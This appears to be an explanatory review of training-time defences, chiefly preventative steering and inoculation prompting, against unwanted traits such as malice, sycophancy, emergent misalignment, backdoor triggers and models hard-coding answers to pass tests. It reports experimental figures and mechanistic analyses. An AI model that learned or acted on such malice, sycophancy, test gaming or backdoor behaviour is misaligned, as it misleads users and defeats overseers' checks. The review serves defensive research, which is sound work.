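If most of the useful examples carry the trait, filtering and rewriting may both be impractical. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' main setup, filtering would leave only 5% of the data, and rewriting the rest could cost more than the data is worth. A developer can then keep the examples and use a defence during training. They can do the same if a model trained on filtered data in a trial run still acquires the trait.

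## Preventative steering and inoculation prompting, step by step

A developer who leaves examples with an unwanted trait in the training data can supply the trait another way during training. In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer adds the trait's vector to the model's activations. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. The developer hopes the weights will change less because the vector or instruction already supplies the trait, and removes it after training.

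The model trains on the same supplied answers with or without the defence, even though the defence sounds like a way to teach the trait. The defence should therefore be judged by how the model behaves once the vector or prompt is gone. Grant and colleagues measured this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 0 for malice before fine-tuning.

| Training answers | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
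|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately malicious | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Openly malicious | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |

They also tried both defences in shorter runs on ordinary answers, which contained no malice. The malice score never rose above 0.0 with steering or 0.4 with inoculation, so the defences did not add malice themselves. However, at these settings the defences only partly worked on the openly malicious answers. Even when the score is low, other prompts may bring the trait back, as Tan and colleagues found when they told an inoculated model that it was evil.

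### Adding the vector during training

For each training example, the model reads the prompt and the supplied answer as usual. At one layer ℓ, preventative steering makes the same change as ordinary steering, moving the activation of every token from h_ℓ to

h_ℓ + αv_ℓ

where v_ℓ is the trait vector and α the strength. The later layers work with the changed activation, and the loss is calculated from their output. Each training step then updates the LoRA matrices and leaves the vector fixed. After the last step, the developer removes αv_ℓ.

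Grant and colleagues add the vector to the output of layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for both prompt and answer tokens. They do not rescale the vector, so their main strength of 2 adds twice the average difference between malicious and neutral answers. They train for three passes through the malicious answers in batches of 32, or about 439 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. For other models, they choose the layer at the same relative depth, such as layer 23 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

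The steering vector's strength is the hardest setting to choose, because a strong vector can also keep the model from learning habits we want. Grant and colleagues measured this side effect by training on openly malicious answers written in capital letters.

| Strength | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
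| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 lowers malice by 15 points and capitals by 16. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowers malice by about as much but lowers capitals by 46 points. No strength in the table removes nearly all the malice while keeping most of the capitals. The best strength also differs between models. A rule based on retained capitals gave 2 for Qwen2.5-7B, 3 for Qwen2.5-14B and 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer can't simply copy the value from another model.

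### Inoculating against one trait out of several

Two teams working separately published the first papers on inoculation prompting in October 2025. Daniel Tan, a member of one team, suggested the name both adopted.

Tan and colleagues added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." to every example in their set of maths answers in capitalised Spanish. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these examples and tested it without the prompt on 100 general requests. The model answered in English and often used capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training data contained no answers in capitalised English or uncapitalised Spanish.

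The separation was imperfect, since inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitalisation less well. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result depended on the system prompt used in testing. After inoculation against Spanish, the model gave capitalised English answers 75% of the time when the prompt described a helpful assistant and asked it to be concise, but 35% of the time without the request to be concise. Tan and colleagues first wrote in the paper's title that the method can "suppress" traits, then changed the word to "reduce" for the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

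In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt only to the Spanish half, the model learned to answer in French. This version requires knowing which examples show the unwanted trait.

Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment from three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking and unusual artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The last dataset contains nothing harmful, yet training on it also made GPT-4.1 misaligned. In all three cases, the model gave far fewer misaligned answers when trained with the same prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The evaluation used 100 answers to each of eight questions and three training runs per dataset. The result held in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

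The inoculated models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. The one trained on insecure code kept writing it after the prompt was removed, probably because the model had been prompted to be malicious, not to write security holes. In a coding assistant, this defence would therefore prevent the broad misalignment but leave a serious fault.

Small changes in a prompt's wording had a large effect on how well it worked. Prompts containing the word "malicious" brought misalignment close to zero, while "You are evil." was much less effective. A longer prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

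Tan and colleagues also inoculated against a backdoor, using their dataset in which a special string in the prompt accompanies insecure code. An inoculation prompt stating that the model is malicious only when it sees the string made the string much less effective at triggering misalignment. A prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" also had this effect. Prompts that did not mention a trigger worked much less well. To use this method, a developer therefore has to suspect a backdoor, but doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples contain it.

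The last test concerned subliminal learning. GPT-4.1, prompted to love owls, wrote about 30,000 examples of random numbers. Training another copy on them raised how often it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Inoculation prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one telling the model to hate them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than the preference the prompt expressed. Tan and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

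### Hard-coded answers, sycophancy and harassment

The second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), asked whether a model could still learn a useful skill from flawed data. Their paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They mainly compared their method with a model that was trained normally and then given a safety instruction at test time. They usually averaged results over at least five training runs.

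In the first experiment, the researchers trained the base model Qwen2-7B on Python problems that each came with one visible test. Every training answer cheated by returning the value that the test expected. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. After training, the researchers gave the model new problems without the instruction and checked its code against the visible test and two hidden ones. With two of the four prompts, the model solved more problems correctly than before training, even though the training data contained no honest solutions. The cheating answers probably still taught it Python syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, were much less effective.

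The sycophancy experiment fine-tuned Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 problems about greatest common divisors. In each one, the user proposed a correct answer, and the model's response praised the user, agreed and worked through the solution. Since the user was always right, the data contained no examples of disagreement. The experiment then measured how often the model agreed with wrong answers.

Most prompts that told the model the user was correct reduced this false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the problems. Prompts that asked for praise made the model praise the user less, but mostly did not reduce its agreement with wrong answers. A prompt meant to prevent sycophancy therefore has to target the specific behavior to be prevented. Small changes in wording can also matter, as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." worked far better than the same sentence beginning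 with "Respond".

For harassment, the researchers trained Qwen2-7B on 24,000 replies, selected for being both persuasive and toxic, from a Reddit forum where people argue about each other's opinions. Four of the five inoculation prompts lowered the harassment score below that of the model with a safety instruction. Asking for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply worked better than asking for a "harassing" one, and asking for a reply that would trigger a moderation system did not work. The successful prompts also slightly raised the persuasiveness score, though the model that judged persuasiveness may have given politer replies higher scores.

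### Position, number of prompts and loss

The instruction can go in the system prompt, where Tan and colleagues put it, or in the user's message. Wichers and colleagues chose the user's message because, in early experiments, this reduced the model's capabilities less. Grant and colleagues found that the system prompt gave more protection. After training on openly malicious answers, the malice score was 13.2 with the instructions in the system prompt and 31.6 with them in the user's message. Both findings could reflect the same trade-off between blocking a trait and learning the rest of the data, but they come from different models and tasks.

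Grant and colleagues found that drawing a prompt at random from a list for each training example was less safe than using one prompt throughout. They measured the effect with the same capitalised malicious answers as before.

| Prompts in the list | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| 5 | 61.5 | 82.2% |
| 10 | 81.4 | 97.3% |

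The longer lists also contain different wordings, which could explain some of the jump from two prompts to three. Different wordings can't explain a similar result for sycophancy, where three prompts that left scores of 5.0, 5.2 and 4.6 when used alone left a score of 41.1 when the researchers switched between them at random. A single fixed prompt therefore protects best, but in this setup it also stopped the model from learning the harmless habit.

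Which tokens count in the loss affects how much of the habit of writing in capitals survives. Grant and colleagues repeated the Spanish-and-capitals test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ordinary questions. Training with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish." almost eliminated Spanish every time, but how much capitalization the model kept varied enormously, measured relative to a model trained without the prompt.

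| Training answers | Training settings | Capitals kept |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into Spanish | Loss on all tokens | 35% |
| Translated into Spanish | Loss on answer tokens only | 92% |
| Translated into Spanish | Tan and colleagues' settings | 98% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Loss on all tokens | 3% |
| Written in Spanish by the model | Tan and colleagues' settings | 58% |

Tan and colleagues train only on answer tokens, with a higher learning rate and a single pass through the data. Grant and colleagues used these settings but could not reproduce the opposite result. A prompt asking for capitals still cut the Spanish score from 99.3 to 21.5. They found no explanation for the disagreement.

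On malicious data with three prompts, computing the loss only on answer tokens improved both inoculation results. The malice score fell from 31.6 to 23.9, and the share of letters the model wrote in capitals in the capitals test rose from 54.8% to 75.1%. Steering's malice score hardly changed. Leaving the prompt out of the loss is therefore a sensible default for inoculation, as it already is in instruction tuning.

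Longer training can weaken the protection. With three inoculation prompts, the malice score was 1.2 after a one-pass run and 31.6 after a three-pass run. With steering, it rose less, from 23.6 to 33.3. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of the same problem with inoculation in their coding and harassment experiments, and suggest that long training overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. Developers should therefore test a defence at the full length of the planned run.

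### Choosing a prompt or vector before training

Training a model for every candidate prompt would be expensive. Wichers and colleagues propose a cheaper way: give each prompt to the original model, measure how strongly it brings out the unwanted trait, and choose the strongest. A simple calculation shows why this might work. Let T be the original model's trait score without a prompt, E its score with the prompt, and D the score of the training answers. If training brings the model's behaviour under the prompt from E to D, and a fraction k of that change carries over to use without the prompt, the final score is

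T + k(D − E)

Suppose T is 0, D is 90 and k is 1. A prompt that raises the original model's score to 80 leaves a final score of 10, while a prompt that raises it only to 20 leaves a score of 70.

The same calculation applies to wanted traits, so a good prompt should bring out the unwanted trait and little else. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on playful, brief answers. Asking for brevity during training kept the model from becoming brief and left it almost as playful as ordinary training did. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness blocked both traits, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. Across eight traits, k was usually close to 1.

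In the main experiments, the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the trait and how well it protected against it was 0.90 for a task on rating restaurant reviews, 0.69 for harassment, 0.57 for sycophancy, and 0.57 for hard-coded answers in the Mixtral model. These figures include neutral and unrelated instructions, so they partly reflect the easy distinction between relevant and irrelevant prompts. Three of the sycophancy prompts elicited the trait strongly but protected poorly, while none that failed to elicit it worked, so the method is better at rejecting bad prompts than at finding the best one.

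The formula failed completely for Qwen2-7B in the coding task. None of the prompts made the original model cheat, probably because it was a base model, but several protected it. The formula also leaves out the number of prompts, which mattered a lot in Grant and colleagues' experiments.

For a trait vector, the equivalent test is to steer the original model and see whether the trait appears. Grant and colleagues also check the training data by running a few hundred examples through the original model with the vector switched on and calculating the cosine similarity between the trait vector and the direction in which training would push the activations. For malicious data, the similarity was 0.0122 without steering and −0.0214 with the malice vector at strength 2, so training would push the activations towards malice in the first case and away from it in the second.

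The check correctly predicted which vectors would work across traits. At strength 5, the malice vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector reduced malice only from 91.7 to 81.4. But a negative value does not guarantee a large reduction. The hallucination vector passed the check on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. A vector that fails the steering test can also still work during training. A pirate vector that did not make Qwen3-4B talk like a pirate still cut pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5 when used during training.

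### What each method requires

Both methods require the developer to name the trait in advance, so neither helps with a side effect that nobody has thought of. The developer also needs a way to measure the trait, to compare candidates and test the result. If every example gets the same treatment, the developer doesn't need to label which ones carry the trait. Wichers and colleagues tried inoculation on data without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, although the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

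Inoculation otherwise needs only control of the training prompts, so Tan and colleagues could use it on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without access to the model's weights. Preventative steering needs access to the activations at every training step, so in practice it can be used only on an open model or one's own.

Steering also needs a usable vector, and Qwen3-4B posed the same problem as gpt-oss-20b. Grant and colleagues asked it for 1,000 malicious answers, but their judge rated none as malicious because nearly all were refusals. The vector from these answers separated refusals from normal answers and gave no protection. They then ran answers written by Qwen2.5-14B through Qwen3-4B and calculated a new vector from Qwen3-4B's activations. Steering with that vector lowered the malice score after training from 90.4 to 42.2.

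## Why supplying a trait during training stops a model from learning it

The usual explanation for both preventative steering and inoculation prompting is that the vector or prompt already supplies the trait, so training on the answers does less to build it into the weights. This is partly right, but it applies to the two defences in different ways.

### A toy model with one number

Suppose that a single number measures a trait. The training answers have a level of 3, the model has a level of m = 1, and the defence adds an amount a during training. The loss is

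L = ½(3 − m − a)²

and training pushes m by an amount proportional to

−dL/dm = 3 − m − a

Without a defence, the push is +2, and m rises from 1 to 3. If the defence adds 2, the push is zero and m stays at 1. If it adds 4, the push is initially −2, and m falls until m + 4 equals 3. When the added 4 is removed, the model's level is −1, lower than at the start.

| Added during training | Initial push | Initial loss | Model's own level after training |
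|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +4 | 8 | 5 |
| 0 | +2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

If a is the amount of the trait added during training, the model's final level of the trait is 3 − a, wherever it starts. The initial loss is lowest when the addition cancels the push toward the trait, and a stronger addition raises the loss again. Subtracting the trait during training should make the model learn more of it.

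In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on maths answers in Spanish, French and German. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made the model use much more Spanish afterwards, as the toy model predicts. The same method increased sycophancy in a smaller model, but subtracting an "evil" vector did not increase misalignment in Qwen3-32B trained on obvious lies. Prompts did not fit the toy model, because a negated prompt doesn't act like a negative amount of the trait. During training, telling the model never to speak Spanish made it learn less Spanish, much as telling a model to hate owls had protected it against a preference for owls.

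### Setting the two defences to a comparable strength

A strong enough vector or prompt can stop a model from learning almost everything in the data, so a fair comparison of the two needs a common measure of strength. Grant and colleagues used their capitals test, in which the model trains on openly malicious answers written in capital letters. They looked for the shortest list of inoculation prompts that preserved at least half of the undefended model's capitals. That list had three prompts, and the model trained with it wrote 54.8% of its letters in capitals. A vector of strength 2 came closest to that rate, at 50.8%.

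On the main malicious dataset, these settings produced similar malice scores, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation. During training, malice jumped early and then levelled off with steering, but rose gradually with inoculation.

Steering and inoculation were matched less closely on other models. At the closest settings on Llama-3.1-8B, the malice score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation. But in the capitals test, the steered model wrote 97% of its letters in capitals and the inoculated model wrote 83%, so some of inoculation's advantage may come from a stronger setting.

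### The direction of the push

In a real model, the counterpart of the toy's push is the direction in which training would move an activation. Grant and colleagues compared it with the malice vector v by calculating

C = average over tokens of cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

where h is the activation at layer 20. If C is positive, training pushes the activations towards malice. They measured C on 200 malicious training examples before any fine-tuning, along with the average loss per token.

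| Added | C | Loss per token | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0122 | 3.703 | 91.7 |
| Malice vector, strength 2 | −0.0214 | 3.968 | 33.3 |
| Three malice prompts | 0.0023 | 3.358 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 | 3.831 | about 87 |

The cosines are small, but they are averages over thousands of tokens, and without a defence the average along a random direction was close to zero. Steering reversed the push towards malice, as adding 4 did in the toy example, while inoculation brought it close to zero, as adding 2 did.

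Steering with a random vector of the same length also made training push back, but along the random vector. The data had not been pushing the model in that direction, so this did not offset the push towards malice. The model learned almost as much malice as it would have without a defence.

Training changes activations only by changing weights, which all tokens share, so the gradient at one token also affects the activations at others. Grant and colleagues therefore took a single training step on each of 100 malicious examples and measured the change in activations with any steering or inoculation removed. Compared with an undefended step, a step with steering moved the layer-20 activations away from malice in all 100 cases, and a step with inoculation did so in 93.

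The difference persisted after full training. Compared with the original model's activations, the undefended model's lay 5.7 units further towards malice and the inoculated model's 2.2 units further. The steered model's lay 7.0 units in the opposite direction, so steering had overshot. Yet the steered model scored 33.3 for malice and the original model 0, so the steered model must have learned some malice that this one direction doesn't capture.

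As in the toy example, the reversed push weakened during training, from −0.0226 to −0.0040, while the activations settled at their new position. But the activations can move too far. At a strength of 100, they ended up more than 800 units from where they began, and the model wrote gibberish.

### Forcing the gradient

These measurements don't prove that the push along the malice vector causes anything. To test this, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient itself. Let g be the direction in which training would move an activation, let v have length 1, and let s = g · v. They replaced g with

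g′ = g − sv − |s|v

If s is 2, the component along v becomes −2, and if s is −2, it stays there. Training can then push along v only away from malice. Other runs forced the component towards malice or removed it. Each intervention applied to every token at every layer, during one pass through the data.

| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from malice | Forced towards malice | Component removed |
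|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component towards malice made a model malicious even when it trained on ordinary answers, raising its score from 0.0 to 97.7. On malicious data, similar changes along a random direction left the undefended score between 90.2 and 91.8. The sign of this component can therefore determine whether the model becomes malicious.

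But removing the component along the malice vector barely reduced what the undefended model learned. This is the toy model's biggest failure, because it has only one direction to learn along and predicts that a model with no push in that direction will learn nothing. A real model can learn malice through other directions. Inoculation therefore does not work by bringing the push along the malice vector close to zero, and it still protected the model after that component was removed. Steering protected the model somewhat less after the removal, so part of its effect does depend on that component.

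Forcing the gradient also makes models less coherent. Forcing an undefended model towards malice lowered its coherence to 31.0 on malicious data and 47.5 on ordinary data. Forcing the gradient for more than one pass made models incoherent whichever direction it was forced. Steering itself changes the gradient mostly in other directions, with at most about 8% of the squared size of the change lying along the malice vector.

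### What happens to the loss

If a defence accounts for the malice in a training answer, the model's loss on that answer should fall. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss from 3.703 to 3.358 per token, so the model gave each token a probability about 1.4 times as high on average. Steering at strength 2 instead raised the loss to 3.968, about as much as a random vector of the same length did.

At lower strengths, the malice vector made the answers easier to predict. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and at strengths above 1 it was higher than without steering. But the malice score kept falling, from 63.3 at strength 1 to 2.8 at strength 9. Steering can therefore protect a model even when it makes the training answers harder to predict.

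The toy shows why. Adding 4 gives the same loss as adding nothing, but the push points the other way. For a real model, the chain rule gives the slope of the loss as the strength α changes:

dL/dα = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ) · v

where the sum runs over all tokens. While training still pushes the activations towards malice, a slightly stronger vector lowers the loss. Once training pushes them back, a stronger vector raises it. The loss is lowest where the total push changes sign, and Grant and colleagues found that C changed sign between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75. With the inoculation prompts also present, the lowest loss moved to a strength of 0.25. The prompts had apparently supplied some of what the vector would otherwise have added.

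In an earlier abstract, Grant and colleagues attributed the two defences to "distinct mechanisms". They are more cautious in the revised paper, where they suggest that the loss and the gradient may summarise the same underlying change, with the loss giving the size of the model's errors and the gradient giving their direction.

### Removing a trait the model already has

In the toy model, the final level of a trait depends on the amount added during training, not on its starting level, so steering should also remove a trait that a model has already learned. Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7 for malice and trained it again on the same data. Without a defence, it ended at 91.4. Steering lowered that score by 61.0 points, and inoculation lowered it by 0.7. The reduction from steering grew from 8.9 points at strength 0.5 to 88.4 at strength 9. At each strength, steering removed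 almost as much malice from this model as it had prevented in the original one, with a difference of at most 2.8 points.

Inoculation does not fit the same formula. If a prompt added a fixed amount of malice, it should remove about as much of the trait as it prevents, but no list of one to ten prompts removed more than 1.6 points from this model. A prompt may instead act like a request for a particular level. With a prompt for level 3, a model at level 1 rises to 3 and a model already at 3 stays there, so training pushes neither to change. Grant and colleagues suggest a similar reason: once a model has learned the trait, it already predicts malicious answers well, so a prompt can do little to reduce the loss further.

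Inoculation can still help a little when the trait is weaker. One model scored 34.3 after training on moderately malicious answers, and more training without a defense lowered its score to 30.3. With a single fixed inoculation prompt, the score fell to 25.5, averaged over six prompts each used separately, and with steering it fell to 2.1.

Steering also reduced other learned habits. It lowered pirate speech from 87.9 to 12.9 and writing in capitals from 97.8 to 25.1, while inoculation lowered them only to 80.2 and 96.6. This is a substantial advantage for a developer who has to keep training a model on flawed data after it has picked up a trait. But steering did not reduce hallucination.

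### Traits and models that do not fit

Grant and colleagues repeated their main measurements for six traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for malice on three other models. In all nine settings, steering reversed the push, so that it pointed away from the trait, and shifted it further than inoculation did. The size of the shift poorly predicted the amount of protection. For a seventh trait, answering in Spanish, steering at the usual strength did not reverse the push.

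| Trait and model | C without defence | C with steering | Score without defence | With steering | With inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Malice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

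Steering strongly reversed the push towards the hallucination vector but prevented little hallucination, possibly because the model learns to invent facts mostly through directions that the vector misses. On Qwen3-4B, a related measure showed that training without any defence already pushed away from the vector, so steering had no push towards it to reverse. Steering barely changed the final hallucination score, from 99.2 to 98.5, while inoculation lowered it to 56.3.

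Spanish is the opposite case, because steering blocked it completely but barely changed C. The chosen strength happened to fall in a narrow range where the average cosine was near zero. At strengths of 1.5 and 3, C was clearly negative. Sycophancy is odd in a different way, because the undefended push was slightly away from the sycophancy vector, at −0.0013, yet training made the model highly sycophantic.

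Grant and colleagues also asked whether inoculation is just steering with a prompt. They measured how the malice prompts shifted the activations at each layer, then trained a model with those average shifts added as vectors at all 28 layers. The model scored 13.0 for malice, so the vectors protected it better than the prompts had. But the gradients from training with the vectors were less similar to inoculation's (an average cosine of 0.428) than the gradients from training with no defense were (0.665), so the vectors protected the model through a different training signal. Adding the full shift at every layer may compound it, so a different way of steering might still imitate inoculation more closely.

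### Explaining away

Bhalla and colleagues give a more general account, in which a defence "explains away" an unwanted trait so that training no longer has a reason to teach it. They start from a standard result about training with a reward r and a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. The best possible model π* is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. They then treat the reward as a combination of scores cᵢ for separate concepts, such as helpfulness and flattery:

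log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

K(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. An unwanted trait u contributes one term to the sum. A prompt P explains it away if it already makes answers with the trait more likely by a similar amount:

log π₀(y | x, P) − log π₀(y | x) ≈ λ log c_u(x, y)

where λ is the strength of the effect. Training then only has to supply the other terms.

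For example, suppose a model flatters the user in one answer out of ten, so the odds of flattery are 1 to 9. If half the training answers contain flattery, training has to multiply the odds by 9 to make them even. If a prompt already multiplies them by 9, the model has nothing left to learn about flattery, and the odds return to 1 to 9 when the developer removes the prompt. This works because the written training answers determine the final odds. A reward that multiplied any starting odds by 9 would teach the same amount of flattery with or without the prompt.

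The sum also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Malicious answers that are always in capitals violate this assumption, which may be one reason a single malice prompt also stopped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from learning to write in capitals.

Bhalla and colleagues describe steering, filtering and changes to the reward as other ways of removing the same term. To test these methods, they added traits to the training data for Llama-3.1-8B, including cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins. For supervised training, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts to show the trait. For preference training, they wrote new pairs for 5% of the prompts, in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. Without a defence, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test prompts.

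Inoculation, steering and subtracting a trait score from the reward all substantially reduced the planted traits, though by varying amounts. Deleting the tokens that carried the trait was less reliable for traits such as formality, which aren't confined to a few words. The test shows that the methods work in a fairly realistic training process, but not why. A model that had learned to show a trait only when it saw the inoculation prompt could have given the same result when tested without the prompt.

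The loss measurements are more informative, and they support the explaining-away account of inoculation, because inoculation prompts made malicious answers more likely. They don't support it for steering at the strengths that protect best. The account could still hold for the particular words that express malice, because Grant and colleagues averaged the loss over all the words in an answer.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* gives a less formal explanation, that the prompt makes a bad action benign. If the user asks for insecure code, the model does not betray them by writing it. This fits the finding that training on insecure code requested for teaching does not cause broad misalignment. But it does not explain why "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also works, since that prompt does not make the action any more benign. A member of Wichers and colleagues' team later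 gave a different explanation, that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen the bad persona. In Grant and colleagues' main experiment, however, the prompts reduced training's push towards malice to nearly zero but did not reverse it.

### Traits tied to the training prompt

Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), argue that some of inoculation's apparent protection does not depend on what the prompt asks for. If every training example contains the same prompt, the model may learn to show the trait mainly when that prompt is present. It then scores low on a test without the prompt, even though it has learned the trait. Any fixed prompt could have this effect, and it would lower scores for wanted traits as well as unwanted ones.

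They tested this idea in seven setups from earlier work on inoculation. As controls, they used irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a statement that the model is a perfume designer in New York. In five of the setups, irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed some traits. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, they instead made both traits spread more to general questions. The coding experiment was inconclusive.

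Even switching between ordinary system prompts after training could reduce emergent misalignment. Riché and Warncke trained one model on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and another with "You are a helpful assistant". When both were tested with the second prompt, the first model showed much less emergent misalignment.

Rewording the inoculation prompt provided another test, because a model can't tie a trait to one fixed text if the text keeps changing. In one setup, about 10,000 training answers were playful and written in French. A fixed prompt asking for playfulness suppressed both traits. With thousands of rewordings, most of the French returned, but playfulness increased only slightly. Rewording also brought back much of the unwanted trait in most other setups. These results fit Grant and colleagues' finding that longer lists of prompts protect less. They aren't decisive,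 because changing the wording may also interfere with genuine inoculation.

Riché and Warncke also point out that a prompt asking for exactly what the training answers contain, such as insecure code, leaves the model almost nothing to learn, so it blocks the wanted skill along with the side effect. Their results come from single training runs, so the size of any one effect is uncertain. They conclude that inoculation, when it works well, acts mainly on the unwanted trait, and they do not claim that conditioning explains everything.

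### Neutral prompts and random vectors as controls

Grant and colleagues compared random facts and vectors with malicious ones on openly malicious data. If the effect came only from tying a trait to something present during training, the random ones should protect a model just as well.

| Added during training | Share of undefended malice that remained |
|---|---|
| One malice prompt | 2% |
| One sycophancy prompt | 66% |
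| One neutral instruction | 95% |
| One random fact | 97% |
| Malice vector | 36% |
| Sycophancy vector | 95% |
| Random vector | 98% |

The figures for the control prompts are averages over several prompts. Results for the sycophancy prompts varied widely, with final malice scores from 12.1 to 84.0. When Grant and colleagues repeated the test with malicious answers in capitals, neutral and random prompts again left at least 92% of the malice, regardless of which tokens counted in the loss. They got the same result with Tan and colleagues' settings. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a study of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, prompts that asked for the unwanted trait likewise reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did.

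This is strong evidence that the content of the prompt or vector matters, but it doesn't rule out some conditioning. Grant and colleagues had trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they switched to Qwen's default prompt for testing, the steered model's malice score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. So most of the malice the defended models had learned depended on the system prompt used in training.

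A prompt can also block traits it doesn't mention. When a model was trained on the malicious answers in capitals, a single prompt for capitals alone left 18% of the malice. This makes sense if a model can tie everything in an answer to a prompt that accounts for only part of it. The effect was much weaker with three such prompts, which left 80% of the malice, and with Tan and colleagues' settings, which left 79%.

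The two teams' results on irrelevant prompts may differ partly because the teams measured different kinds of traits. Grant and colleagues trained on answers that all contained malice. In three of Riché and Warncke's setups, the unwanted trait was emergent misalignment, which is an indirect effect of narrower training. Conditioning may weaken indirect effects first. But this can't be the whole reason, since irrelevant prompts also weakened traits that Riché and Warncke put directly into the training answers.

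On balance, conditioning alone explains both defences poorly, but it can account for a sizeable part of inoculation's measured benefit in some setups. Researchers can measure that part by training a second model with an irrelevant prompt and testing both models with a system prompt that neither saw during training.

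## Penalties and added data compared with the other defences

Preventative steering and inoculation prompting supply the unwanted trait during training. Other defences penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, remove the trait's directions from the activations, or mix examples of good behaviour into the data. Kaczér and colleagues compared several of these with preventative steering and inoculation prompting. They considered a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants to prevent broad misalignment without interfering with what each customer is trying to teach.

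### Penalties on probabilities and activations

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. For the next token, it is

D_KL = Σₖ p(k) log(p(k) / p₀(k))

where p(k) is the probability that the model in training gives to token k and p₀(k) is the original model's probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new model gives the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.51, and if it swaps them, 1.76. Training with a KL penalty minimises

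L_total = L + λ D_KL

where L is the usual next-token loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With LoRA, the original probabilities are easy to obtain, because developers can switch off the added matrices and run the same text again.

The penalty doesn't require anyone to name the unwanted trait, but it also limits wanted changes. The size of this effect depends on the text used to calculate the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues use the training examples, so the penalty works against the answers the model is supposed to learn. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, uses separate examples of good behaviour, which leaves the model freer to change how it responds to the training prompts.

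A second penalty applies to activations:

L_total = L + λ ‖h − h₀‖²

h concatenates the activations of all tokens at every fifth layer, and h₀ is the same list for the original model. Kaczér and colleagues found that this penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. After training on bad medical advice, the undefended model gave misaligned answers to general questions 19.75% of the time, compared with 20.2 to 21.7% for models trained with the penalty at five strengths from 0.01 to 1. Since a hundredfold increase made so little difference, the penalty may have been too weak at all five strengths.

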